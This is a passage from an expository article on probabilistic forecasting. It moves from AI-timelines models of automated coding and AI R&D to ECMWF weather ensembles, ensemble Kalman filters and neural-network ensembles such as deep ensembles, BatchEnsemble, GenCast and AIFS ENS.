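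They defended the accelerating curve with a conceptual argument. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a curve can reach infinity with finite computing only if it grows faster than an exponential. If the premise is right, growth must accelerate eventually, but the argument doesn't establish when or by how much. To estimate this, Lifland judged how much harder one doubling is than another before checking what $\alpha$ his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. The new model uses a median of 8%, partly because 30% reproduces the past poorly.

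Their answer to the nanosecond example is more convincing. They argue that the doubling time should depend on the current horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In Bayesian terms, the two inputs need a joint prior, because changing one while holding the other fixed tests a combination nobody believes.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old simulation and moved the forecast date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. The acceleration factor remained influential, and according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), it alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The note's author, Thomas Kwa, reduced the model's 33 parameters to 8 and dropped time horizons. He describes his input ranges as educated guesses and considers it infeasible to test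 the model on earlier data because AI automated very little research before 2025. A simpler model makes the influence of each guess easier to see, but the guesses still determine the forecast date.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to set the capability required for automated coding. One is based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the growth would take about 44 months.

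Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave him similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges a possible unconscious bias towards existing views. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these percentiles for the arrival of an automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

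| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three started from the same model and largely the same evidence, but they used different inputs and adjusted the output differently. Halstead, for instance, thought the model was overconfident and lowered the model's probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

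In November 2026, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than 4% probability to a factor that high.

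In response, they kept only the simulated trajectories that matched METR's estimate. This simple way of conditioning a prior on data is equivalent to giving each trajectory a weight of 1 or 0. The remaining trajectories gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, a more demanding milestone than automated coding. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later because the remaining trajectories grew more slowly.

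Conditioning adds the missing likelihood to the simulation, but the result now depends on the tail of the prior. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 trajectories would have reached a factor of 1.7, and those contain unusual combinations of inputs that the forecasters had little reason to examine closely. The February median also treats the factor as known, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A surprise of this size can mean that the model's inputs or its structure were wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

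## Ensembles of physical simulations

In the running example, an error in the present value shrinks by a fifth at every step. In the atmosphere small errors usually grow, at a rate that depends on the weather at the time. A one-line equation with no random noise behaves in the same way:

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t).$$

The table follows two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Start at 0.400 | Start at 0.401 | Difference |
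|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.137 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.997 | 0.70 |

By step 10 the two forecasts no longer resemble each other. The difference between them grows unevenly, and shrinks by a factor of eight between steps 3 and 4. An interval whose width depends only on the horizon, like those of the ARIMA models, would therefore be too wide in some situations and too narrow in others.

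Edward Epstein set out the general problem in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). He treated the laws of the atmosphere as deterministic and the starting state as uncertain. If the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)$, its probability density $p$ obeys a continuity equation,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(p f),$$

which means that probability moves through the space of possible states but the total stays at 1. Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a weather model. The model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has about a billion variables, and a grid with only two values for each would have $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ cells.

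*Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis, 2014) describes Epstein's alternative, which was to calculate only how the means, variances and covariances change. In the one-line equation, if $x_t$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the next mean is $4m(1-m)-4v$, so forecasting the mean requires the variance. The next variance requires the averages of $x^3$ and $x^4$, and those require the averages of still higher powers. The forecaster has to cut the sequence off somewhere, and for a full weather model even the covariances are too numerous to store.

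In 1974 Cecil Leith examined a Monte Carlo approximation, which runs the ordinary model from a small number of randomly drawn starting states. Averaging even a few of these runs, called members, improves the forecast. At lead times so long that forecasts have no skill, a member and the real weather are like two independent draws from the climate, each with variance $\sigma^2$. A single forecast then has an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, while the average of $M$ members has $(1+1/M)\sigma^2$. With eight members this is $1.125\sigma^2$, close to the $\sigma^2$ from always predicting the climatological mean.

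### The ensemble at ECMWF

ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) introduced ensembles into their daily forecasting in 1992. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the current version, which began operating on 12 May 2026. It consists of two separate ensembles:

| | Medium-range | Sub-seasonal |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 perturbed, 1 control | 100 perturbed, 1 control |
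| Grid spacing | about 9 km | about 36 km |
| Horizon | 15 days | 46 days |
| Runs per day | 2 | 1 |
| Time step | 7.5 minutes | 20 minutes |

Each run begins with an estimate of the present state, which meteorologists call the analysis. Observations are too sparse to determine a billion variables, so data assimilation combines them with a short forecast from the previous analysis. In its simpler, three-dimensional form it looks for the correction $\delta x$ to that forecast that minimises

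$$J(\delta x) = \tfrac12\,\delta x^\top B^{-1}\delta x + \tfrac12\,(H\delta x-d)^\top R^{-1}(H\delta x-d).$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the observations and the values the forecast implies for them, $H$ converts a correction to the state into a change in those values, and $B$ and $R$ are the error covariances of the forecast and the observations. ECMWF uses a four-dimensional version, which fits the model's evolution to observations spread over a 12-hour window. The minimum is the most probable state if both kinds of error are Gaussian, because the squared terms are the negative logarithms of Gaussian densities.

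ECMWF estimates the uncertainty in the analysis from the differences among 50 more assimilations, run in parallel. Each adds its own random noise to the observations, with the variance that the assimilation assumes for their errors. According to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*, these errors are assumed to be unbiased and Gaussian, and the assimilations also perturb soil moisture, sea-surface temperature, sea ice and the forecast model. If an instrument is less accurate than its assumed variance implies, the results will differ too little.

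These assimilations finish too late for the forecast, so ECMWF substitutes six-hour forecasts from the previous batch. These lack the latest observations, and ECMWF shifts them towards the main analysis $x_c$:

$$x_j = x_{\text{EDA},j} + F\left(x_c-\bar x_{\text{EDA}}\right).$$

Until May 2026 the shift applied to the whole difference between the analysis and the average of the 50, without the filter $F$. *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Tropical Cyclone Freddy in 2023, this made about a third of the members start with a badly deformed storm, and some storms had two centres. This probably happened because adding and subtracting cyclones in slightly different places does not produce one cyclone in a new place. The filter now limits the shift to waves longer than about 250 km, so each member keeps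 its own small-scale structure, and none of the 50 storms has a major deformation. The average CRPS of a large-scale pressure field improved by less than 0.5%, so an ensemble can contain physically impossible starting states without much effect on a standard score.

### Perturbations chosen because they grow

Forecasts that start only from the parallel assimilations do not spread out enough. ECMWF therefore adds perturbations based on singular vectors, the patterns of small change that grow fastest over the next 48 hours. If the linear operator $M$ carries a small perturbation $x$ forward by 48 hours, the leading singular vector maximises

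$$\frac{\langle EMx,\,Mx\rangle}{\langle Dx,\,x\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the ordinary inner product and the operators $E$ and $D$ define the size of the final and the initial perturbation, measured by energy. The next vector maximises the same ratio among patterns orthogonal to the first, and so on. ECMWF computes 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and a few more around tropical cyclones, on a coarse grid that represents no waves shorter than about 950 km. Each member receives a random combination of them with Gaussian coefficients.

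An ensemble built this way combines non-random directions with random coefficients. It leaves out errors that would stay small or die away, so it is not a plain random sample of the starting uncertainty.

Suppose the analysis has independent errors of variance 1 in each of 1,000 directions. Over two days, errors in ten of the directions grow fivefold and the rest shrink by half. The total variance goes from 1,000 to $10\times25+990\times0.25\approx498$. The ten growing directions account for half of this, so an ensemble that perturbs only those ten would have half the correct variance on day two. Increasing the perturbations by 41% makes the total variance correct on day two but not at other horizons. At the start, the ensemble's standard deviation is only 14% of the true one, and even on day two the spread along the ten directions is too large.

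ECMWF gives several reasons for accepting this. With far fewer members than directions, a random sample might miss the unstable directions on some day. Its spread would then be small, and forecasters would wrongly take the weather to be predictable. In one case, singular vectors captured a major shift to a blocked weather pattern that random perturbations missed. In a simplified atmospheric model, a small spread among singular-vector members reliably indicated a small spread in a much larger random ensemble.

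The argument about sampling is weaker than the others. If forecasters knew the distribution of analysis errors and drew 50 states from it, the sample variance in every direction, including the unstable ones, would be correct on average, with a standard error of about 20%. The main difficulty is that they don't know this distribution, as ECMWF also acknowledges. Random noise with the wrong structure may contain very little of the patterns that grow.

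The size of the perturbations is partly tuned. ECMWF scales the Gaussian coefficients by a factor, currently 0.0175, that its developers chose because it gives adequate spread. If this ensemble's spread matches its average error, the match is therefore partly a result of that tuning.

### Random changes to the model's physics

Perturbing only the starting state would assume that the model is perfect. Clouds, turbulence and many other processes are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas called parametrisations. Since November 2024, ECMWF has randomly varied 27 uncertain elements of these formulas, covering convection, clouds, radiation, exchanges with the surface, turbulent mixing and the drag of mountains on the wind.

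Each element has its own probability distribution, anchored to its value in the unperturbed model, and its own random field, which varies smoothly over the globe. The field combines two components, one that changes over about 1,000 km and 3 days and one that changes over about 3,000 km and 30 days. One ensemble member might therefore have unusually strong mixing over western Europe for several days while another has unusually weak mixing there.

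These distributions are chosen inputs, much like priors, and changing them changes the spread. In May 2026 ECMWF adjusted them because near-surface winds varied too much between members. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* describes the new wind spread as smaller and more realistic. The scheme represents errors in the elements its developers decided to vary, but it cannot represent a process that is missing from all the members.

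Once the starting states and random fields are ready, the 51 forecasts run independently, each through 2,880 time steps. If 15 of the 50 perturbed members have more than 10 mm of rain in a city on day six, the estimated probability is 30%. Counting members this way does not require the forecast distribution to be Gaussian. Although many of the starting perturbations come from Gaussian draws, their nonlinear growth can skew the distribution or divide the members into separate groups.

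### The ensemble Kalman filter

ECMWF's parallel assimilations each solve their own minimisation problem. The ensemble Kalman filter uses the members themselves to estimate the forecast covariance and then updates all of them with the same gain. Its forecast step moves every member through the model, with its own random noise $w_i$:

$$x_i^- = f(x_i,w_i), \qquad m^- = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^-, \qquad P^- = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i^--m^-)(x_i^--m^-)^\top.$$

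The update step uses the Kalman gain from the section on parametric forecasts, with the ensemble's covariance in place of the exact one:

$$K = P^-H^\top(HP^-H^\top+R)^{-1}, \qquad x_i = x_i^- + K\,(y+e_i-Hx_i^-), \qquad e_i\sim N(0,R).$$

The software never has to form the full covariance matrix $P^-$. With a billion variables, a 50-member ensemble has $5\times10^{10}$ numbers to store, a ten-millionth of the number of distinct entries in $P^-$.

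Adding the noise $e_i$ to the measurement keeps the updated members from being too close together. In the particle-filter example, the members were 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the reading was 5 with an error variance of 0.25. The members have a variance of 1.67, so the gain is 0.87. Without $e_i$, they would move to 4.74, 4.87, 5.00 and 5.13, with a variance of 0.03. The correct variance is $(1-0.87)\times1.67\approx0.22$. The noise adds the missing $K^2R = 0.19$ on average. According to *The Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Roth, Hendeby and colleagues, 2017), the original 1994 version omitted this noise and underestimated the uncertainty. Later variants, called square-root filters, reach the correct variance by rescaling the members instead.

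All four members survive with equal weight, unlike in the particle filter.

### When the forecast has two peaks

The ensemble Kalman filter's forecast step works for any distribution, but its update step assumes a Gaussian one, because the gain depends only on means and covariances and the same linear rule adjusts every member.

*A Gaussian mixture ensemble transform filter* (2011) tests the update on a case that could describe a storm with two possible tracks. At first, the position is equally likely to be near $-3.14$ or near $3.14$, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. An instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 4 then measures 3.14. Bayes' rule barely moves either peak but lowers the probability of the left one from 50% to 24%.

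The ensemble Kalman filter cannot transfer probability from one peak to the other. It uses one variance for the whole ensemble, 10.9, which gives a gain of 0.40. The right-hand group stays centred on 3.14, and the left-hand group moves to $-0.60$, where the storm almost certainly isn't. The results below are for an unlimited number of members:

| | Exact answer | Ensemble Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
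| Mean | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Chance of a position below 0 | 24% | 34% |
| Chance of a position between −1 and 1 | 1.8% | 26% |

The mean and standard deviation are tolerable, but the filter assigns about 14 times too much probability to the region between the tracks. In the published test, the result was still qualitatively wrong with 2,000 ensemble members.

The same paper includes a test in which a particle moves at random between two valleys, with a measurement every 10 time units. Increasing the ensemble from 20 to 100 members reduced the ensemble Kalman filter's error in the mean by only 18%, from 1.03 to 0.84. The error of a rank histogram filter, which does not assume a Gaussian for the measured quantity, fell from 0.66 to 0.27. But in a test with two variables, only one of them measured, the rank histogram filter had a larger error than a Gaussian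 filter (3.94 against 2.33), so dropping the assumption does not guarantee a better filter.

Two peaks tend to appear when observations are far apart in time. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (2026) explains that nonlinear dynamics can carry neighbouring members into different regimes between observations, whereas frequent observations keep them together. The measurement can also create the peaks. In another of that paper's experiments, the instrument measures the fourth power of the state, up to a limit, and so cannot distinguish positive from negative values. The ensemble Kalman filter failed at every dimension tested. If the members are symmetric around zero, it fails because the covariance between a value and its fourth power is zero, which makes the gain zero, so the measurement does not change the members.

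However, the update is also exact for non-Gaussian forecasts whenever the state equals a multiple of the measurement plus a remainder, of any shape, that is independent of the measurement. *Exact affine conditioning beyond Gaussians* (2025) demonstrates non-Gaussian cases, including some with several peaks or a ring shape, in which the error kept falling as the ensemble grew, while other linear updates that are exact for Gaussians levelled off at a fixed error. Exactness depends on how the measurement relates to the state, which a histogram of the members does not show.

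### Localisation and inflation

With 50 ensemble members, two unrelated quantities typically have a sample correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. The filter treats this chance correlation as real, so a thermometer reading in Lisbon slightly changes the estimated temperature in Tokyo.

One such error is harmless, but the errors accumulate. Suppose the temperature in Tokyo and 100 distant quantities each have variance 1 and are all unrelated to each other. Each distant quantity is measured with an error variance of 1. These measurements contain no information about Tokyo, so the variance of its temperature should stay at 1. A 50-member filter reduces it to about 0.41, and 1,000 such measurements would reduce it to about 0.05. The ensemble ends up tightly clustered around a value that the distant measurements have shifted at random.

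Localisation removes most of these correlations by multiplying each entry of the covariance matrix by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 with distance:

$$P^-_{\text{loc}} = \rho\circ P^-.$$

Localisation also lets the filter correct the state in more directions. Fifty members differ from their mean in at most 49 independent directions, so the unlocalised filter can correct the state only along those 49, out of a billion. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* notes that localisation typically removes this restriction. Some systems instead perform a separate update for each region, using nearby observations. *Efficient Data Assimilation for Spatiotemporal Chaos* explains that the ensemble then has to represent only the unstable directions within a region, which are far fewer than those of the whole globe. However, localisation also removes real long-distance correlations,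 and developers have to choose the localisation distance.

Small ensembles would be overconfident even without distant measurements. If the forecast and the instrument both have variance 1, the variance after the update should be 0.5. But the ensemble only estimates the forecast variance, and an underestimate lowers the updated variance more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The updated variance therefore averages about 0.47 with ten members and 0.495 with 50. The next forecast starts from this narrower ensemble, so the filter gives more weight to the forecast and less to the next measurement. After many cycles it may give the measurements almost no weight, which engineers call divergence.

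Inflation counteracts this by multiplying the forecast covariance by $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ slightly above zero. A value of 0.1 moves each member about 5% further from the mean. Roth and colleagues describe inflation and localisation as essential parts of operational filters. The spread therefore depends partly on a number the designers choose, as it does with ECMWF's factor of 0.0175.

### More members or a finer grid

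ECMWF has used 50 perturbed members for its medium-range forecasts since December 1996. The expected CRPS of a calibrated ensemble is proportional to $1+1/M$, so changing the number of members from $M_1$ to $M_2$ changes the score by

$$100\,\frac{M_1-M_2}{M_2(M_1+1)}\ \text{per cent}.$$

Leutbecher calculates in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that increasing an ensemble from 50 to 100 members improves the score by 1%, and cutting it from 50 to 20 worsens the score by 3%. For research, he recommends using fewer than ten members with fair scores, which saves computing time but requires exchangeable members. In 2017 he noted that ECMWF's way of generating members did not fully meet this condition.

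Users who worry about rare events gain more from a larger ensemble. If an event has a probability of 2%, the chance that no member shows it is 36% with 50 members and 13% with 100. In *Convergence of forecast probabilities with increasing ensemble size* (2023), Craig, Tempest and colleagues ran 1,000 members of a regional model with a 2 km grid. The sampling error fell at the usual square-root rate only once the ensemble was large enough, and the tails of the distribution needed more members. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) used a neural network to produce 7,424 members, a number it describes as infeasible for physical models.

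Running more members leaves less computing time for finer resolution. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of grid columns and roughly doubles the number of time steps, so each member takes about eight times as much computation. In the computing time needed for 50 members at 9 km, ECMWF could run about 400 at 18 km or 6 at 4.5 km. By the formula above, increasing the ensemble from 50 to 400 members improves the CRPS by only 1.7%, so the coarser grid would be worthwhile only if it made the forecasts less than 1.7% worse. Reducing the ensemble to 6 members would worsen the CRPS by 14%, and the finer grid would have to make up for that.

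By this arithmetic, once an ensemble is fairly large, finer resolution helps more than extra members. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (2025) also found that resolution mattered more than the number of members in ECMWF's 9 km and 36 km wind forecasts, and that adding 36 km members to a sufficiently large 9 km ensemble did not necessarily help. Wind near the ground depends strongly on terrain, so the advantage of finer resolution may be smaller for pressure or for winds high in the atmosphere.

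The choice between a finer grid and more members matters less when forecasts are corrected using past errors. *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts* (2018) compared temperature forecasts from ensembles with grids of 18 to 45 km and 8 to 254 members. Correction strongly reduced the differences in score between these configurations, presumably because much of the weaker configurations' disadvantage was systematic error.

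*A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (2020) argues for global grids of 1 to 3 km, but against reducing the number of ensemble members to free the computing power they need. It considers 50 members important for forecasting extreme events and events that combine several variables, such as strong wind with heavy rain. Average scores for a single variable are a poor measure of skill in forecasting either, so the studies above do not refute this argument.

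For longer forecasts, ECMWF has chosen more members over a finer grid. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* records that its sub-seasonal ensemble grew from 51 members to 101 in June 2023 and went from two runs a week to one a day. Until then, the ensemble had used a finer grid for the first 15 days. If only grid columns and time steps are counted, a forecast day on the coarse grid takes about a 43rd of the computation of a day on the 9 km grid. Running all 101 members for 46 days therefore takes about a seventh of the computation of one medium-range ensemble run.

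### How the centres' ensembles differ

The first operational ensembles sampled uncertainty in the initial conditions in different ways. ECMWF used singular vectors, which identify errors that will grow. NCEP used breeding, which identifies errors that have grown recently by repeatedly running a perturbed and an unperturbed forecast, shrinking the difference between them to a small size and adding it to the next analysis. Canada's weather service, which began its ensemble in 1995, ran parallel assimilations with perturbed observations.

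Since October 2006, researchers have been able to compare such systems in TIGGE, an archive of ensemble forecasts from 13 global centres. The name originally stood for THORPEX Interactive Grand Global Ensemble, after the international research programme that created the archive. Lock, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) report in *TIGGE at 20* that the centres still use different models, assimilation methods and representations of uncertainty, so their ensembles have different strengths and weaknesses.

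The centres share many of the same observations, so large differences in spread for the same day must come partly from how they build their ensembles. These differences do not show which ensemble is right, because two calibrated forecasts can have different widths, as the ideal and climatological forecasters did. Ensembles must be compared with many outcomes to find which are too narrow. Agreement between centres does not prove their forecasts right either, since their models may share errors, a problem that also affects multi-model climate ensembles.

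A difference between two centres is also hard to trace to its cause, because they usually differ in model, analysis and perturbations at once. One way to separate these is a transplant experiment, which runs one centre's model from another centre's starting states. ECMWF cites such work from 1999 as showing that differences between operational forecasts usually came from the analyses and not from the models. That finding supported the early decision to perturb only the starting state, but comparing forecasts in this way would not have revealed an error common to both models. The systems have also changed over time. ECMWF added random physics in 1998, parallel assimilations in 2010 and a new physics scheme in 2024, so its part of the 20-year record covers several different ensembles.

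## Ensembles made with neural networks

In a physical ensemble, the members differ because developers perturb the starting states and the physics. Neural networks offer two further ways to make members, and forecasters use the word "ensemble" for both. Developers can train several networks separately and compare their forecasts, or they can use a single network, called a generator, that takes random numbers as an extra input and produces a different forecast for each draw.

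Forecasts from separately trained networks differ where the training data don't determine the right fit, so the spread between them reflects uncertainty about parameters. Members produced by a generator differ because the same inputs can lead to different futures, which the noise term represents in the running example.

### Several networks trained separately

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, gives each member different data:

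1. Draw a new training set of the original size, with replacement.
2. Train a model on it.
3. Repeat, average the forecasts and use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original observations and repeats others. For a time series, the forecaster uses the block or residual bootstrap in the first step. In the running example with 50 observations, differences among the members' forecasts would add roughly the 0.66 of variance that the plug-in formula leaves out.

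A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017, trains every network on all the data. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and in the order of the training examples. Many different sets of weights let a large network fit the data about equally well, and training from different initial weights leads to different sets. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) notes that bagging can make neural networks worse because each one learns from fewer distinct examples, and that random initial weights already produce useful differences between networks.

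Suppose each of $K$ networks outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Picking a network at random and drawing from its Gaussian gives a distribution with mean $\bar\mu$, the average of the $\mu_k$, and variance

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The average of the members' variances represents random noise, called aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning. The variance of the members' means represents uncertainty about the model, or epistemic uncertainty.

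For example, five networks forecast a town's electricity demand as 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 megawatts, each with a standard deviation of 3. The average of their variances is 9 and the variance of their means is 8, so the total variance is 17. Treating the mixture as a single Gaussian gives a 95% interval from 91.9 to 108.1 megawatts.

Now suppose a factory opened last week and raised expected demand to 110. All five networks were trained on data from before the opening, so all five forecasts are too low. If the noise still has a standard deviation of 3, the 95% interval covers only 26% of outcomes. Training fifty networks instead of five would not help, because their forecasts would also cluster around 100.

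The same thing happens whenever members share part of their error. Let each member's error have variance 1, and let the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The error of the ensemble mean then has variance $\rho+(1-\rho)/K$, but the expected variance among the members is only $1-\rho$. With ten members, the corresponding standard deviations are:

| Correlation between members' errors | Error of the ensemble mean | Disagreement among members |
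|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

As the correlation rises, the error grows and the disagreement shrinks. Networks with the same design and training record are likely to be near the bottom of this table.

### Does a deep ensemble approximate a posterior?

A Bayesian forecast averages predictions over the posterior distribution of the parameters. A deep ensemble averages them over the sets of parameters found by several training runs. If each run produced a random draw from the posterior, the two forecasts would differ only by sampling error.

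In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov defended the interpretation of neural network ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference. The posterior for a network's weights has many separate peaks, and networks at different peaks can make different forecasts. Separate training runs reach several of these peaks. Dropout and similar approximations are derived more explicitly from Bayesian inference, but they stay close to one peak and so can miss much of the variety in forecasts.

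The objection is that training searches for a good fit and does not draw at random. In the running example, the squared error has a single minimum, so every run ends at the same coefficient wherever it starts. The runs do not disagree at all, even with a record of only ten values. A large network has many minima, but ordinary training does not ensure that the share of runs reaching a peak equals its posterior probability. If two peaks have probabilities of 90% and 10% and half the runs end at each, the ensemble gives them equal weight.

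The members can become true posterior draws if training adds the missing randomness. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the objection to dropout, proves this for linear models with Gaussian noise. Each member receives its own draw from the prior and its own noisy copy of the data. In the earlier Bayesian example, the prior had a weight of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the data had a weight of 0.75 and a standard error of 0.115. The members then have the posterior's mean and a variance of

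$$0.25^2\times0.2^2+0.75^2\times0.115^2\approx0.01.$$

That is a standard deviation of 0.1, exactly as in the posterior. For nonlinear networks the result is only a motivation.

*A Rigorous Link Between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild and colleagues, 2023) derives deep ensembles and variational Bayesian methods from one optimisation problem over probability distributions. The ordinary deep ensemble corresponds to the version without the term that pulls the distribution towards a prior. This supports the view that the methods are related, but not the claim that the ensemble's members are draws from a Bayesian posterior. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of several networks in FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, only as an informal approximation to Bayesian inference.

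The dispute affects how a user should interpret close agreement among predictions. Agreement among samples from a posterior means that the data and the prior together leave little doubt, whereas agreement among the members of a deep ensemble may mean only that training reliably produces the same predictions.

### Cheaper members

Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. BatchEnsemble, introduced in 2020, lets the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ has two short vectors, $r_k$ and $s_k$, that rescale its rows and columns:

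$$W_k = W\circ(r_k s_k^\top).$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate members have 10 million weights, while BatchEnsemble has 1.02 million.

Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether such members differ enough to be useful. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on a standard set of small photographs. The disagreement between its members' predicted probabilities was 0.002, compared with 0.037 for a deep ensemble. Its logarithmic score was 0.230, close to a single network's 0.237 and far from the deep ensemble's 0.152. In a simpler network for recognising handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and almost always made the same predictions.

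Blørstad and colleagues found the opposite on time series. They built a recurrent network with ten BatchEnsemble members and used it to forecast monthly US electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne, five steps ahead. The network had 10,790 parameters, compared with 55,380 for a deep ensemble of ten separate networks, and achieved a better logarithmic score on both series. BatchEnsemble was better calibrated on electricity, while the deep ensemble was better calibrated on temperature.

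Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks make it hard for the members to diverge because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture. They acknowledge that this does not explain the result for handwritten digits, where the network did not reuse weights this way. Zamyatin and colleagues cite network size and training length as reasons their results are worse than those of the original 2020 work.

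The split of the variance is more direct evidence that the members differ than a good score, since a single network can score well too. Blørstad and colleagues report this split for a dataset of Californian house prices, in a test that included districts with more extreme features than any in the training data. The last column below is the square of the typical error they report, on the same scale as the variance.

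| Method | Average of members' variances | Variance of their means | Total | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 | about 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.226 | about 0.29 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.111 | about 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.386 | 0.417 | about 0.03 |

BatchEnsemble's members did disagree on the unfamiliar districts, though much less than the deep ensemble's. Both ensembles' predicted variances were too large, but BatchEnsemble's was between three and four times its actual squared error, while the deep ensemble's was about 13 times. These averages suggest that more disagreement is not always better, although a few extreme districts may dominate them.

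### From average forecasts to random draws

The first neural weather ensembles mostly combined networks trained to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible futures. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the average has a weak storm in both places. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this smoothing makes the members too similar and the spread too small.

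Such an ensemble lacks the first part of the variance formula. In the running example, perfectly trained networks of this kind would all forecast 2.56 for the third step, so their spread would be zero, although the true standard deviation is 1.43. A generator supplies the missing part by producing possible futures instead of averages. The table compares the three best-documented global systems.

| | GenCast | AIFS ENS | FGN |
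|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google DeepMind | ECMWF | Google DeepMind |
| Trained networks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Parameters | 57 million | 229 million (version 1) | 180 million per network |
| Random input | Noise that becomes the next state | Noise at every point of an internal grid | 32 numbers for the whole globe |
| Training objective | Remove noise from real states | A score based on the CRPS | Fair CRPS |
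| Time step | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | about 31 km | 0.25° |

GenCast is a diffusion model that uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to refine random noise into the state 12 hours later. Feeding each result back in extends the forecast to 15 days. Alet and colleagues compared 56 GenCast members with ECMWF's 50 physical ones throughout 2023, using the fair CRPS. GenCast was better on more than 96% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. ECMWF refined the grid of its physical ensemble in the middle of that year, so half of the comparison is with the earlier, coarser version.

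### AIFS ENS

ECMWF's generator began as AIFS-CRPS. For each past date in training, two copies of the network start from the same analysis, receive different noise and forecast the state six hours later. The loss compares both forecasts with the single analysis for that time, using the "almost fair" CRPS, which is nearly the same as the fair score (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

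With only two members, the fair score is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Making the distribution too wide worsens the average score, because each copy has its own independent noise and both forecasts often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it. If outcomes are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average score is 0.56 when the network's standard deviation is correct, 0.61 when it is half as large and 0.66 when it is twice as large. Two members per date are therefore enough to train the network to produce the right spread, given many dates.

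Later in training, the network takes up to twelve steps in a row from its own output, so it also learns from errors that build up over three days. In operation, its members start from the same perturbed states as the physical ensemble.

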